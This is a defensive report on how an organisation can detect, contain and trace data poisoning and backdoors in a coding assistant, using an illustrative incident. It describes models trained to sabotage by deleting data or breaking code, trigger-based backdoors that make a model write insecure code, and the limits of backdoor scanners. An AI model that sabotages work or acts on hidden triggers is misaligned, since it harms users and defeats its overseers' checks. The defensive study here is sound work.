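Human review can also catch sabotage that summaries and average scores miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its summaries and average scores exposed one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly classified all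 five models within two hours. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, but it was lost in the averages. These models made no attempt to hide, so the result is a minimum standard for an audit. Brackenfold can apply this lesson with little effort by having someone read the worst answers from its release tests as well as the overall score.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

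In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of them may repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
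2. It searches the outputs for recurring pieces of text, a technique borrowed from the analysis of DNA.
3. It places each piece in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signals. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The scanner also measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is almost certain of one:

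H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of token k. A trigger that forces a particular reply sharply lowers the entropy. The remaining signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate text is present.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

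| Models tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 detected (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 detected (83%) |
| Clean models | 13 | No false alarms |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, 13 models would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm. The insecure-code result matters most to Brackenfold, but it comes from only two base models, each poisoned three times.

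Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. Brackenfold has the files for its own model and for the base model it downloaded, so it could scan both. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers, and say that triggers which depend on context may be harder to find. The scanner's final step counts repeated phrases or security flaws, so finding a backdoor that recommends one vendor's package would require a new measure.

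The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a model they had backdoored themselves, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in backdoored models looks normal until the trigger appears, so watching attention during normal use would not remove the need for a source of candidate triggers.

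Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The method then ranks groups of prompts by that difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.40 to 0.91 for eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The ranking gives an investigator subjects to look into but doesn't establish whether the model is poisoned, and it depends on the test prompts including something close to the trigger.

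Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy models but not in more realistic settings.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST and other evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report, dated January 2026.

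The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful.

Good results often failed to carry over to new settings. Detectors that worked on images needed substantial changes before they worked on text, and many overfitted to the models used to develop them. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could make a detector less accurate even when the type of model stayed the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other published scanners on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. Brackenfold should therefore test any scanner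 on versions of its own model, some with a harmless backdoor and some without, before relying on the advertised rates.

Backdoors with less reliable triggers can also be harder to detect. In the tests on large language models, four teams' detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely between detectors, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An earlier test on smaller question-answering models found only a slight drop in detection performance. A trigger that works half the time may still be enough for an attacker if a coding assistant reads it every day.

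Some alarms also come from models that nobody has attacked, because training can produce flaws that Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". For example, a model that has seen cows mainly in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. The flaw may be just as serious for a customer, but an investigator who treats it as proof of poisoning will search for a nonexistent attacker.

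Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the improvement did not always hold on new data. Simple classifiers trained on a model's activations were also good at recognising when a backdoor was active, but their training data had to include inputs with the known trigger, so they would help Brackenfold watch for a backdoor it had already found. Reese and colleagues regard detection in large language models as unsolved because there are too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids some of that search by taking its candidates from text the model has memorised.

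### User reports

Customers use the assistant in far more situations than any test covers, so they may find a flaw that every earlier check missed. They are most likely to find targeted errors, because ordinary questions trigger them. Suppose 200 customers use the payment library from the earlier example, and 1% notice and report the missing certificate check. Brackenfold would receive two complaints, which its support staff could easily mistake for reports of ordinary bugs.

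Customers will rarely find a backdoor that has an obscure trigger, although an inexact match can sometimes activate it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. A customer might therefore set off a backdoor with a similar phrase, even if the attacker never uses the real trigger on them.

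A report is most useful if it includes everything the assistant read, since the trigger may be in a file the customer never mentioned. Brackenfold can then run the same input through its previous model. If the old model writes safe code and the new one repeatedly doesn't, something in the latest round of training probably caused the change. The cause could be poison, but it could also be a bad batch of honest data or a change in the training settings.

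### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of models that are poisoned, so it isn't necessarily 90% or 99%.

If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, then 100,000 models include 100 poisoned ones and 99,900 clean ones. The scanner catches 90 of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 999 of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is poisoned is:

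90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Even with a good scanner, only about 8% of alarms would be right if one model in 1,000 were poisoned. That share would rise to about 48% if one in 100 were poisoned, and fall below 1% if one in 10,000 were. Nobody knows how common poisoned models really are.

Other evidence is easier to add if the calculation uses odds. The odds of poisoning start at 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely from a poisoned model as from a clean one (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. The new odds are 90 to 999, which is the same 8% probability.

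Now suppose Brackenfold also knows that an intruder took over a labeller's account and could submit tasks. Assume that the company would find such a takeover in 20% of cases where its model is poisoned and 0.4% of cases where it isn't. The takeover is then 50 times as likely if the model is poisoned, and if it is independent of the scanner's errors, it multiplies the odds by another 50:

(1/999) × 90 × 50 ≈ 4.5, or about 82%

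| Evidence | Chance that the model is poisoned |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Account takeover only | 5% |
| Scanner alarm only | 8% |
| Takeover and alarm | 82% |
| Takeover and a clean scan | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that the scanner can detect the kind of poison the intruder would have used. If it caught only 20% of such cases, a clean scan would lower the chance of poisoning only from about 5% to 4%.

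It matters just as much that the signs are independent. An alarm from a second, equally accurate scanner would raise the chance of poisoning from 8% to 89% if its errors were independent of the first scanner's. If both scanners rely on the same signal, a natural flaw in a clean model could set off both, and the second alarm might add nothing. An account takeover is more useful evidence because such a flaw does not cause one. The takeover also has to fit the suspected poisoning. It provides little support for the alarm if the intruder could only read the data or gained access after training had finished.

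Brackenfold can check an alarm from Microsoft's scanner because the scanner supplies a candidate trigger. The company can try new prompts with and without the suspicious text. If the assistant repeatedly writes insecure code only when the text is present, the behaviour is real whatever the base rate. The test cannot establish who caused the behaviour or whether anyone intended it, so the access logs and training data still matter when the company decides whether to declare an incident.

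## Opening and containing a suspected incident

Brackenfold has to decide whether to declare an incident before it knows whether anyone poisoned its data. Finding out may take weeks, long enough for another monthly release. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan should set out what to do with the system while people look for the cause.

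### When to declare an incident

Brackenfold declares a suspected poisoning when it has evidence of either opportunity or effect, even if that evidence falls short of proof.

Opportunity means that an intruder or a dishonest insider could have changed data, a filter or a checkpoint that a model has used or will soon use. Examples include a labeller's hijacked login and password-stealing malware on a machine that can write to the data store. A software flaw that nobody appears to have exploited does not count, and neither does a theft by someone who could only read the data, though the company would treat that theft as a data breach.

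"Effect" means harmful behaviour or suspicious training examples that nobody can yet explain. For example, a new model might repeatedly leave out a security check that the old model included.

This threshold fits the working definition that Raunak and Cihon presented at a US government workshop in May (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). It closely follows NIST's general definition of an incident, which includes imminent harm, and they list data poisoning as an example. Definitions based on a system's behaviour would apply too late for a poisoned dataset that nobody has trained on yet. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident by how far a system's behaviour departs from ethical norms or safety standards, and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) also starts from behaviour. The Japanese institute keeps the ordinary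 definition of a cybersecurity incident alongside its own, so a team that followed its advice could still act in time.

A low threshold for declaring an incident produces many false alarms. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an account takeover alone implied a 5% chance that the model was poisoned, so 19 out of 20 such declarations would be wrong. Alarms based on effects will often have innocent causes too. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, though the true share of attacks may be higher because the incidents all came from public reports, which would tend to miss covert attacks. Even so, false alarms will be common enough that a declaration must cause little disruption. At Brackenfold, it opens a log, puts one person in charge and authorises steps that staff can easily reverse.

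OWASP would have a team settle more questions before declaring an incident, including whether the event is an attack or a malfunction. That makes sense when a chatbot has started giving odd answers, but with poisoning the team may not know for weeks. OWASP also scores severity from 1 to 4 on five dimensions and uses the highest score. A hijacked account might score 4 for its possible effect on data and 1 on the other four, which would make the incident critical even if the chance of poisoning were only 5%. Brackenfold therefore records how confident it is that poisoning occurred, as well as how bad the damage could be.

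### Testing for innocent causes

Once the incident is open, the team tests other explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the software around the model | Run the same weights with the previous version of that software | The fault disappears |
| A labelling error | Compare the faulty examples with the instructions that labellers received | Many labellers misread the same instruction |
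| Natural drift, a gradual change in what users ask | Give the same model a saved set of last month's inputs | It answers them as it did before |
| Leaked test data, where test questions and answers entered the training set | Write new questions of the same difficulty | The model does much worse on the new questions |

A bug in the training code can look like poisoned data, because its effects are in the weights and remain when the team changes the surrounding software. To rule this out, the team would have to review recent changes to the training code, and perhaps train a small model on the same data with the old code. An intruder who can edit many people's tasks can make a planted flaw look like a shared misunderstanding, so the team should check who last edited each faulty task.

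A more serious weakness of the drift test is that it can miss a backdoor. If an attacker planted one months ago but started using the trigger this week, the model would still answer last month's inputs normally, because none of them contains the trigger. The team might then wrongly blame a change in users' questions, so it also needs to search the inputs behind the complaints for unusual text that they share.

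Test data that leaked into the training set can explain why a model did well in testing and badly with customers, but not why it keeps making one particular security mistake.

The team has to repeat each test many times. As Microsoft points out, a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. If a flaw appears in 10% of answers, a single replay will miss it 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs 29 runs:

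1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%

### What the published playbooks cover

CoSAI's sample playbook for training data poisoning is written in a format that software can execute. The first step runs a program that looks for unusual labels or shifts in the data. A person then reviews the program's scores and judges how likely poisoning is. The playbook has no decision step after this review, so it ends the same way whether or not the reviewer finds poisoning.

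According to CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, which announced the framework, each playbook includes containment steps and recovery procedures. This playbook does not, though it is labelled only as a detection playbook. CoSAI's playbook for attacks on an agent's memory includes steps to isolate the session, alert the security team, investigate and clean up. The format lets one playbook start another, so Brackenfold could add a decision step that starts a containment playbook whenever the reviewer suspects poisoning.

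Under CoSAI's general workflow, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while an engineer does the technical work. CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containment, and to record every action they take. It also recommends keeping the model's raw outputs, because investigators may not be able to reproduce them. The workflow's short-term containment measures, such as emergency prompt filters, rate limits and blocking users, suit attacks on a live model but would not stop a model in training from learning from bad data.

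OWASP's guide gives better advice on working out how far the damage extends. It tells responders to list the affected models, datasets, applications and decisions, as well as other AI systems that use the compromised model's output. That last item matters to Brackenfold because its models are trained on earlier models' solutions. The guide also says that responders to a poisoning need to secure the training data as evidence. But its supply-chain procedure delays storing that data in unalterable form until after the incident, and its procedure for direct attacks, including poisoning, delays changing exposed keys until the eradication stage. Both steps would come too late if an intruder could still get in.

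OWASP's sample time limits for a critical incident are containment within 15 minutes, eradication within four hours and restored service within eight. Brackenfold could switch its live model within 15 minutes if it had prepared to. Eradication within four hours is unrealistic if it means finding the poison, training a clean model and testing it.

The Japanese approach book is more conceptual and leaves detailed procedures to later guides. It assesses a system by observability (how well people can see what the system is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can limit the damage). Without observability, responders may shut down far more than they need to. In one invented scenario, a company's AI makes bad business decisions because a supplier fine-tuned it on mislabelled data. The supplier has no training logs, so nobody can find the cause and the company stops using the AI.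 With complete records, responders find the faulty data and take only the affected components out of service.

The advice to contain the smallest possible part works well for datasets, accounts and features, but less well for a poisoned model, where engineers may be unable to safely replace anything smaller than the entire set of weights. In the AI Safety Institute's better scenario, an AI system also diagnoses and corrects the fault before anyone intervenes. Brackenfold should be wary of this, since CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI tools used in an investigation.

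More official guidance is planned but still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon said that NIST planned to update its incident response practices for attacks on AI. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) was still asking, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, which real incidents would justify new guidance.

### Containment in order

Brackenfold has decided in advance who may order each step. The costs are illustrative and assume that the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

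| Step | Who may order it | Cost of a mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the evidence | Any engineer on call | $500 in storage and staff time |
| 2. Freeze the datasets | Security engineer | $2,000 a day, because new data has to wait |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Security engineer | $5,000, because the contractor loses a day's work |
| 4. Pause affected training runs | Head of training or security engineer | $8,000 a day for idle processors |
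| 5. Hold releases | Head of training or security engineer | $10,000 a day for delayed improvements |
| 6. Restrict the live model | Incident commander | $30,000 in lost use and complaints |
| 7. Replace the live model | Incident commander, after consulting the product manager and a lawyer | $150,000 in refunds and lost sales |

The team copies the evidence first because later steps can destroy it. Ending an intruder's session may erase the record of what the intruder was doing, and stopping a training run discards everything since the last checkpoint. The team hashes each copy and records who handles it, to show later that nobody altered the evidence.

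Freezing means blocking all changes to the affected datasets and sending new deliveries to a separate area. The team freezes the datasets before it revokes credentials, because an intruder whose password stops working can tell that someone has noticed. If the datasets could still be changed, an intruder with a second account could delete the poisoned examples to hide the attack.

Revoking the account's access has to cover every key and session the account created, as well as its password. Brennen advises organisations to decide in advance when to watch an intruder and when to cut them off. Watching might show Brackenfold what the poison looks like, and the separate area would keep it out of training. But the intruder may still be able to change data belonging to the contractor's other customers, so Brackenfold would need the contractor's agreement and a short time limit.

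The team revokes access before pausing training runs, because an intruder with a working key might restart one. It saves a checkpoint before each pause so that a mistaken pause delays the run but loses no work. The team can usually wait until then to hold releases, since a release already needs two people's approval. If a release is due within the hour, the team holds it first.

The team changes the live model last because this affects customers most and because they first have to work out which replacement isn't also poisoned.

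This order is suitable only if an extra hour makes little difference. If an attacker is already using a backdoor against customers, one engineer should restrict the model immediately while another copies the evidence.

A simple calculation helps with the expensive steps. If p is the chance that the model is poisoned, B is the harm that a step would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the step, the step is worth taking when:

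p × B > C

Suppose that replacing a poisoned live model would prevent $2 million of harm and restricting it would prevent half of that. At a 5% chance of poisoning, replacement would cost $150,000 and prevent an expected $100,000 of harm, so it isn't yet worthwhile. Restriction is worthwhile because it would cost $30,000 and prevent an expected $50,000 of harm. The result depends heavily on the guess about harm. If a poisoned model could do $4 million of damage, immediate replacement would be justified.

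One person can order a freeze or pause, but two people must order a restart. Nobody whose account or work is under suspicion may direct the response, even if they would normally be in charge. The freeze and pause controls run from a separate account that the data engineers can't use. This follows the AI Safety Institute's advice to keep an isolated control interface that would still work during an incident.

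### The first 72 hours

At 09:00 on Tuesday 14 July, the labelling contractor tells Brackenfold that an intruder took over a team leader's account on 4 June, 40 days earlier. The account can edit any labeller's tasks before delivery. Brackenfold has trained two models since the takeover. The dates and figures in this example are illustrative.

| Model | Trained | Tasks delivered since the takeover | Status on 14 July |
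|---|---|---|---|
| May | 11–13 May | None | Replaced by the June model, but still in storage |
| June | 10–12 June | 900 | In use by customers since 18 June |
| July | 8–10 July | 5,100, including the same 900 | Release planned for 16 July |

The security engineer declares a suspected incident at 09:20, when the evidence shows only that someone could have poisoned the data. The chief technology officer becomes incident commander. The intruder may be able to read messages between the two companies, so the team switches to a messaging service outside both companies' systems. OWASP recommends preparing such a service in advance.

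By 10:30, the team has copied the contractor's deliveries, the records of both training runs, all three models and its own access logs. It also asks the contractor to preserve its logs. The contractor normally deletes them after 45 days, so the entries from the day of the takeover would have disappeared on 19 July.

A program then compares the older tasks with the hashes that Brackenfold took on delivery. All the older tasks match, which limits the exposure to the 6,000 tasks delivered since 4 June. The team can't narrow this down to one labeller, because the hijacked account could edit every labeller's work.

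By 11:15, the security engineer has frozen the datasets, revoked the contractor's access and paused an experimental run that started from the July model. The head of training has put Thursday's release on hold. The lineage records show that the June, July and experimental models are all affected. The July model is exposed through both the contractor's tasks and the solutions that the June model wrote, since it was trained on both.

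The commander decides what to do about the live model at noon. With a 5% chance of poisoning, the calculation favours restricting it, so the assistant stops changing login, payment and encryption code on its own and only suggests changes for a programmer to review. Engineers load the May model as a standby. By then the June model has been live for 26 days, and the three hours since the notice have added about 0.5% to customers' exposure, which was a reasonable increase to accept in order to preserve the evidence.

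Six reviewers start with the 900 tasks used to train the June model, because customers are using that model. They read the tasks in random order and spend about ten minutes on each. By noon on Wednesday they have read 300 and found 20 that leave out a certificate check in one payment library. The last edit to all 20 came from the team leader's account. If the rest are similar, the 900 tasks contain about 60 planted flaws, probably between 40 and 80.

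The team writes new prompts about the same library and gives each model 50 attempts. The June model leaves out the check in 31 of them, and the May model in one. The company now has evidence of both opportunity and effect, and the two are consistent with each other. At 14:00 on Wednesday, 29 hours after the notice, the commander replaces the June model with the May model.

Returning the May model to service is safe only if that model is clean. The contractor chose 4 June because that was the first suspicious login in its logs, but those logs go back only to 30 May, and the intruder might have used another account earlier. The test on the payment library is reassuring about only one flaw, so engineers keep testing the May model once it is back in service.

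On Thursday, the reviewers finish the first 900 tasks and start on the other 4,200 in the July training set. Lawyers work out whom the company has to notify. The contractor's staff return to work with new logins, but their deliveries stay out of training. When the 72 hours end on Friday morning, the commander reviews every measure. The July model stays on hold, the experimental run is over, and the investigators have a list of suspect data and models.

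If the reviewers had read all 900 tasks and found nothing, and the June and May models had behaved alike, the commander could have lifted the restriction on the live model. The company would still be wise to keep the 6,000 tasks out of future training, since reviewers can miss a well-made flaw and the tasks make up only 15% of the contractor's set. The July model would have stayed on hold until someone had checked its other 4,200 tasks. The log should read "no evidence of poisoning found", which is a weaker statement than "clean".

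### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. CoSAI recommends one every quarter, along with practical drills and simulated attacks that include data poisoning. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-playing version. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences.

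A good exercise for Brackenfold would include some setbacks. The head of training might be on a flight when someone needs to pause a run. Halfway through the exercise, the contractor might correct the date of the takeover from 4 June to 4 May, which would make the May model suspect too and leave the team without an obvious replacement.

Discussion can't test whether the records and switches work, so once a year the company also plants harmless poison in a sealed copy of its pipeline. The organisers alter 100 tasks so that a test model adds a pointless comment whenever it sees an invented library name. They then train several models on the data, some indirectly through another model's solutions. The responders get only a notice from the contractor. The release system rejects anything from the sealed copy, and the organisers delete the data and models afterwards.

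Because the organisers know exactly what they planted, they can score the response. These results are illustrative.

| Measure | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare an incident | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Time to list affected models | 9 hours | 25 minutes |
| Affected models on that list | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Time to switch the live model | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| Planted tasks found within a day | 22 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

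The time taken to list affected models is useful only alongside the number of models missed. In the first exercise, the team overlooked two models that were trained on another model's solutions and never on the contractor's data. Better records fixed that, but the team improved much less at finding the planted tasks, because practice makes people faster without making a well-hidden flaw much easier to see. In a separate drill, the company switches its live service to the previous model and back during a quiet hour.

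### How many organisations are ready

The best available survey is *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance. Of the respondents, 56% did not know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 39% did not know whether it had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one. ISACA reported separately that only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. Among 681 European respondents, 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*.

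These figures reflect what individuals know, and an auditor may be unaware of a process that the engineers use every month. The 12% figure is less open to this problem than the "don't know" answers, but it could still be too low. However, it covers only shutting down or overriding an AI system, which is one of the easier parts of responding to poisoning. An organisation could do both and still not know which of its models had learned from a compromised dataset. ISACA's published results don't cover plans for data poisoning, so the share of organisations that have rehearsed one is unknown, though it is probably well below 12%.

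Having a plan is also weak evidence that an organisation can carry it out. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers about incident response in general. Although 99% of organisations had a formal plan, 73% of respondents said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. Sygnia, the company behind the survey, sells incident response services, so it has an interest in a worrying result.

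## Tracing the poison and recovering a trustworthy model

By Friday 17 July, Brackenfold has contained the incident and knows of one planted flaw. Investigators now have to find everything the intruder's work reached, and the company has to decide which model it can safely sell. Investigators can trace forward from suspect data to every dataset and model that used it, and backward from a bad answer to look for the training examples that caused it. All figures for Brackenfold remain illustrative.

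### Following suspect data forward

The contractor has delivered 180,000 examples so far. Brackenfold trains on 40,000 of them and keeps the rest in storage. The hijacked account touched 6,000, or 3.3% of all deliveries. With lineage records, forward tracing is a simple search. The team lists those 6,000 examples, adds everything made from an item on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears.

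| Item on the list | Connection to the 6,000 tasks | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| June model | Trained on 900 of them | Keeps it out of service |
| 20,000 solutions | The June model wrote them | Removes them from the training data |
| July model | Trained on 5,100 of the tasks and on those solutions | Cancels its release |
| Experimental checkpoints | Started from the July model | Ends the experiment |
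| Ratings since 18 June | Customers were rating the June model's code | Sets them aside |
| 900 newest tasks | No model has used them yet | Keeps them out of training |

The customer ratings are easy to miss because they never passed through the contractor. When a customer approved working code without noticing the missing certificate check, that rating trained the next model to prefer such code.

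The team can trace the poison only as far as its records go. Some customers will have published code that the June model wrote, and Brackenfold's crawler may copy it back with nothing to show where it came from. The team can search newly crawled files for code that uses the payment library without its certificate check, although this will also find mistakes that programmers made on their own.

An item on the list was exposed but may still be harmless. If each month's model learns from its predecessor's solutions, every model after June will be on the list until the company removes those solutions. The list could also be incomplete, since it would omit anything from a second account that the contractor hasn't discovered.

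### Poison Forensics and tracing by groups

Backward tracing is hard because poisoned examples work as a group. For example, one of Boisvert and colleagues' attacks barely worked with 80 poisoned records but nearly always worked with 100. If an attacker plants 200 such records, deleting any one of them leaves 199, and the model behaves just as badly. A method that measures each record's individual contribution could therefore miss all 200.

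*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by testing groups of training examples. The method starts with one observed attack, meaning a misclassified input and the wrong label the classifier gave it.

1. For every training example, the method estimates how the weights would change if the model had not learned from it.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
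3. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, by briefly training the copy to give every possible answer equal probability on those examples while behaving normally on the rest.
4. It tries the attack again on the copy. If the attack works at least as well as before, the cluster is innocent and the method discards it.
5. It repeats the process on what is left until it can discard nothing more.

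Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with images and one with malware. Across these tests, 98.4% to 99.8% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.8% to 99.9% of the poisoned examples. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. In one attack, the poison it missed had little effect, since removing it from the training data lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%.

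The method needs the attack input, the model and the complete training data. The standard backdoor tests also gave it plenty of poison to find, since 10% of the training data was poisoned. For ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million images, the published figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of clean examples. At that rate, a search of 40,000 tasks containing 50 poisoned ones would also flag about 40 clean tasks, and only 55% of the flagged tasks would be poisoned. Shan and colleagues warn that false positives can lead to false accusations. Brackenfold's edit log ties 20 flawed tasks to one account, which is better evidence against an account than any score.

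Later work extended tracing from training examples to the people who supply them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to trace an attack to the participants responsible when many parties train a shared model without sharing their data.

### Attribution for language models

Language model researchers call backward tracing "training-data attribution". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes verbatim attribution, which looks for exact or near-exact copies of an output in the training data, from gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each example influenced the model. A verbatim search can find a memorised password but not a missing line of code. Brackenfold can still search for the payment library's name and read the results, and should do so before trying anything more elaborate.

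The best-known gradient method is the influence function. It estimates what would happen to a particular output if the developer removed one example and trained the model again:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for training example z, the direction in which that example pushes the weights, and g(q) is the gradient for the output under investigation. A high score means the example pushed the model towards the output. H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would contain 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, without trying to estimate which ones caused it.

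It is still uncertain whether the approximations find the right examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical feature or stated a certain fact, so they knew which sentences the full model had learned from. The methods' top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases, and other work in which keyword ranking beat a leading influence method at finding text that stated a fact.

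Results on backdoors vary even more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a fixed trigger. Several established methods were little better than random choice at finding the poisoned examples. Even the strongest, LESS, filled only 6% to 24% of its top ten places with them. The team's own method, RepT, filled all ten on every model. RepT compares examples by the model's internal state just before it answers and by the change in that state that would make the answer more likely.

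The amount of computation needed also depends heavily on the method. The table gives results for finding 250 harmful examples among 5,000 with a 7-billion-weight model, after training either a small set of added weights or all of the model's weights.

| Method | Small set of weights: time, and share of top 100 that was harmful | All weights: time, and share of top 100 that was harmful |
|---|---|---|
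| Influence function | 20 hours, 11% | Ran out of memory |
| LESS | 34 minutes, 85% | 140 hours, 28% |
| RepT | 22 minutes, 99.9% | 26 minutes, 99.8% |

RepT's near-perfect scores are probably due in part to how it was tested. The poisoned examples in the test all began with the same trigger, and the investigators already had outputs that the trigger had produced. Flaws scattered through otherwise ordinary code would have much less in common.

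Newer tools handle far larger datasets and models. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, Brackenfold's 2.44 million items would take under three hours. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with 110 billion weights using four H200 processors. For a company of Brackenfold's size, the main difficulty is now accuracy.

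Reddy and colleagues also tested whether their scores could separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers that models trained on the insecure code gave on subjects other than programming. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% of the time for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

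Such scores can only rank tasks for a reviewer. Suppose 400 of Brackenfold's 6,000 exposed tasks are flawed, which matches the rate reviewers found in the first 300. The average flawed task would have about 760 clean ones ranked above it at 86.5%, and about 2,200 at 60.4%. Ranking all 40,000 tasks would put about 5,300 clean ones above it even at 86.5%, so the team should trace forward first and rank only the tasks that search finds. Tracing an insecure answer back to insecure code may be easier than the task in the experiment, but nobody has measured it for this kind of flaw.

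Attribution scores can also change with the details of training. *Small edits, large models* (2026) warns that the order of the examples can add noise to scores from a single training run, and that the method's own checks do not reveal this noise. *DebugLM* (2026) describes attribution signals as unstable when a model goes through several stages of training, as Brackenfold's does. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls data attribution a fundamental open problem.

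The best check on a ranking is to remove the highest-ranked examples, train again and see whether the behaviour goes away. *Concept Influence* (2026) did this with models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from fine-tuning. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the behaviour, and training only on those examples made it worse. Brackenfold could run the same check on a small model, with little compute, before acting on a ranking.

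### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | It blocks the patterns it recognises | The model is unchanged, and other flaws get through |
| Further safety training | Nothing beyond the behaviour that testers measure | A backdoor may survive and become harder to find |
| Machine unlearning | Usually nothing that anyone can prove | Success depends on the type of poison |
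| Return to an earlier checkpoint | No influence from data that arrived after its training | The date of entry may be wrong |
| Retraining without the suspect data | No influence from the data left out | Unidentified poison stays in |

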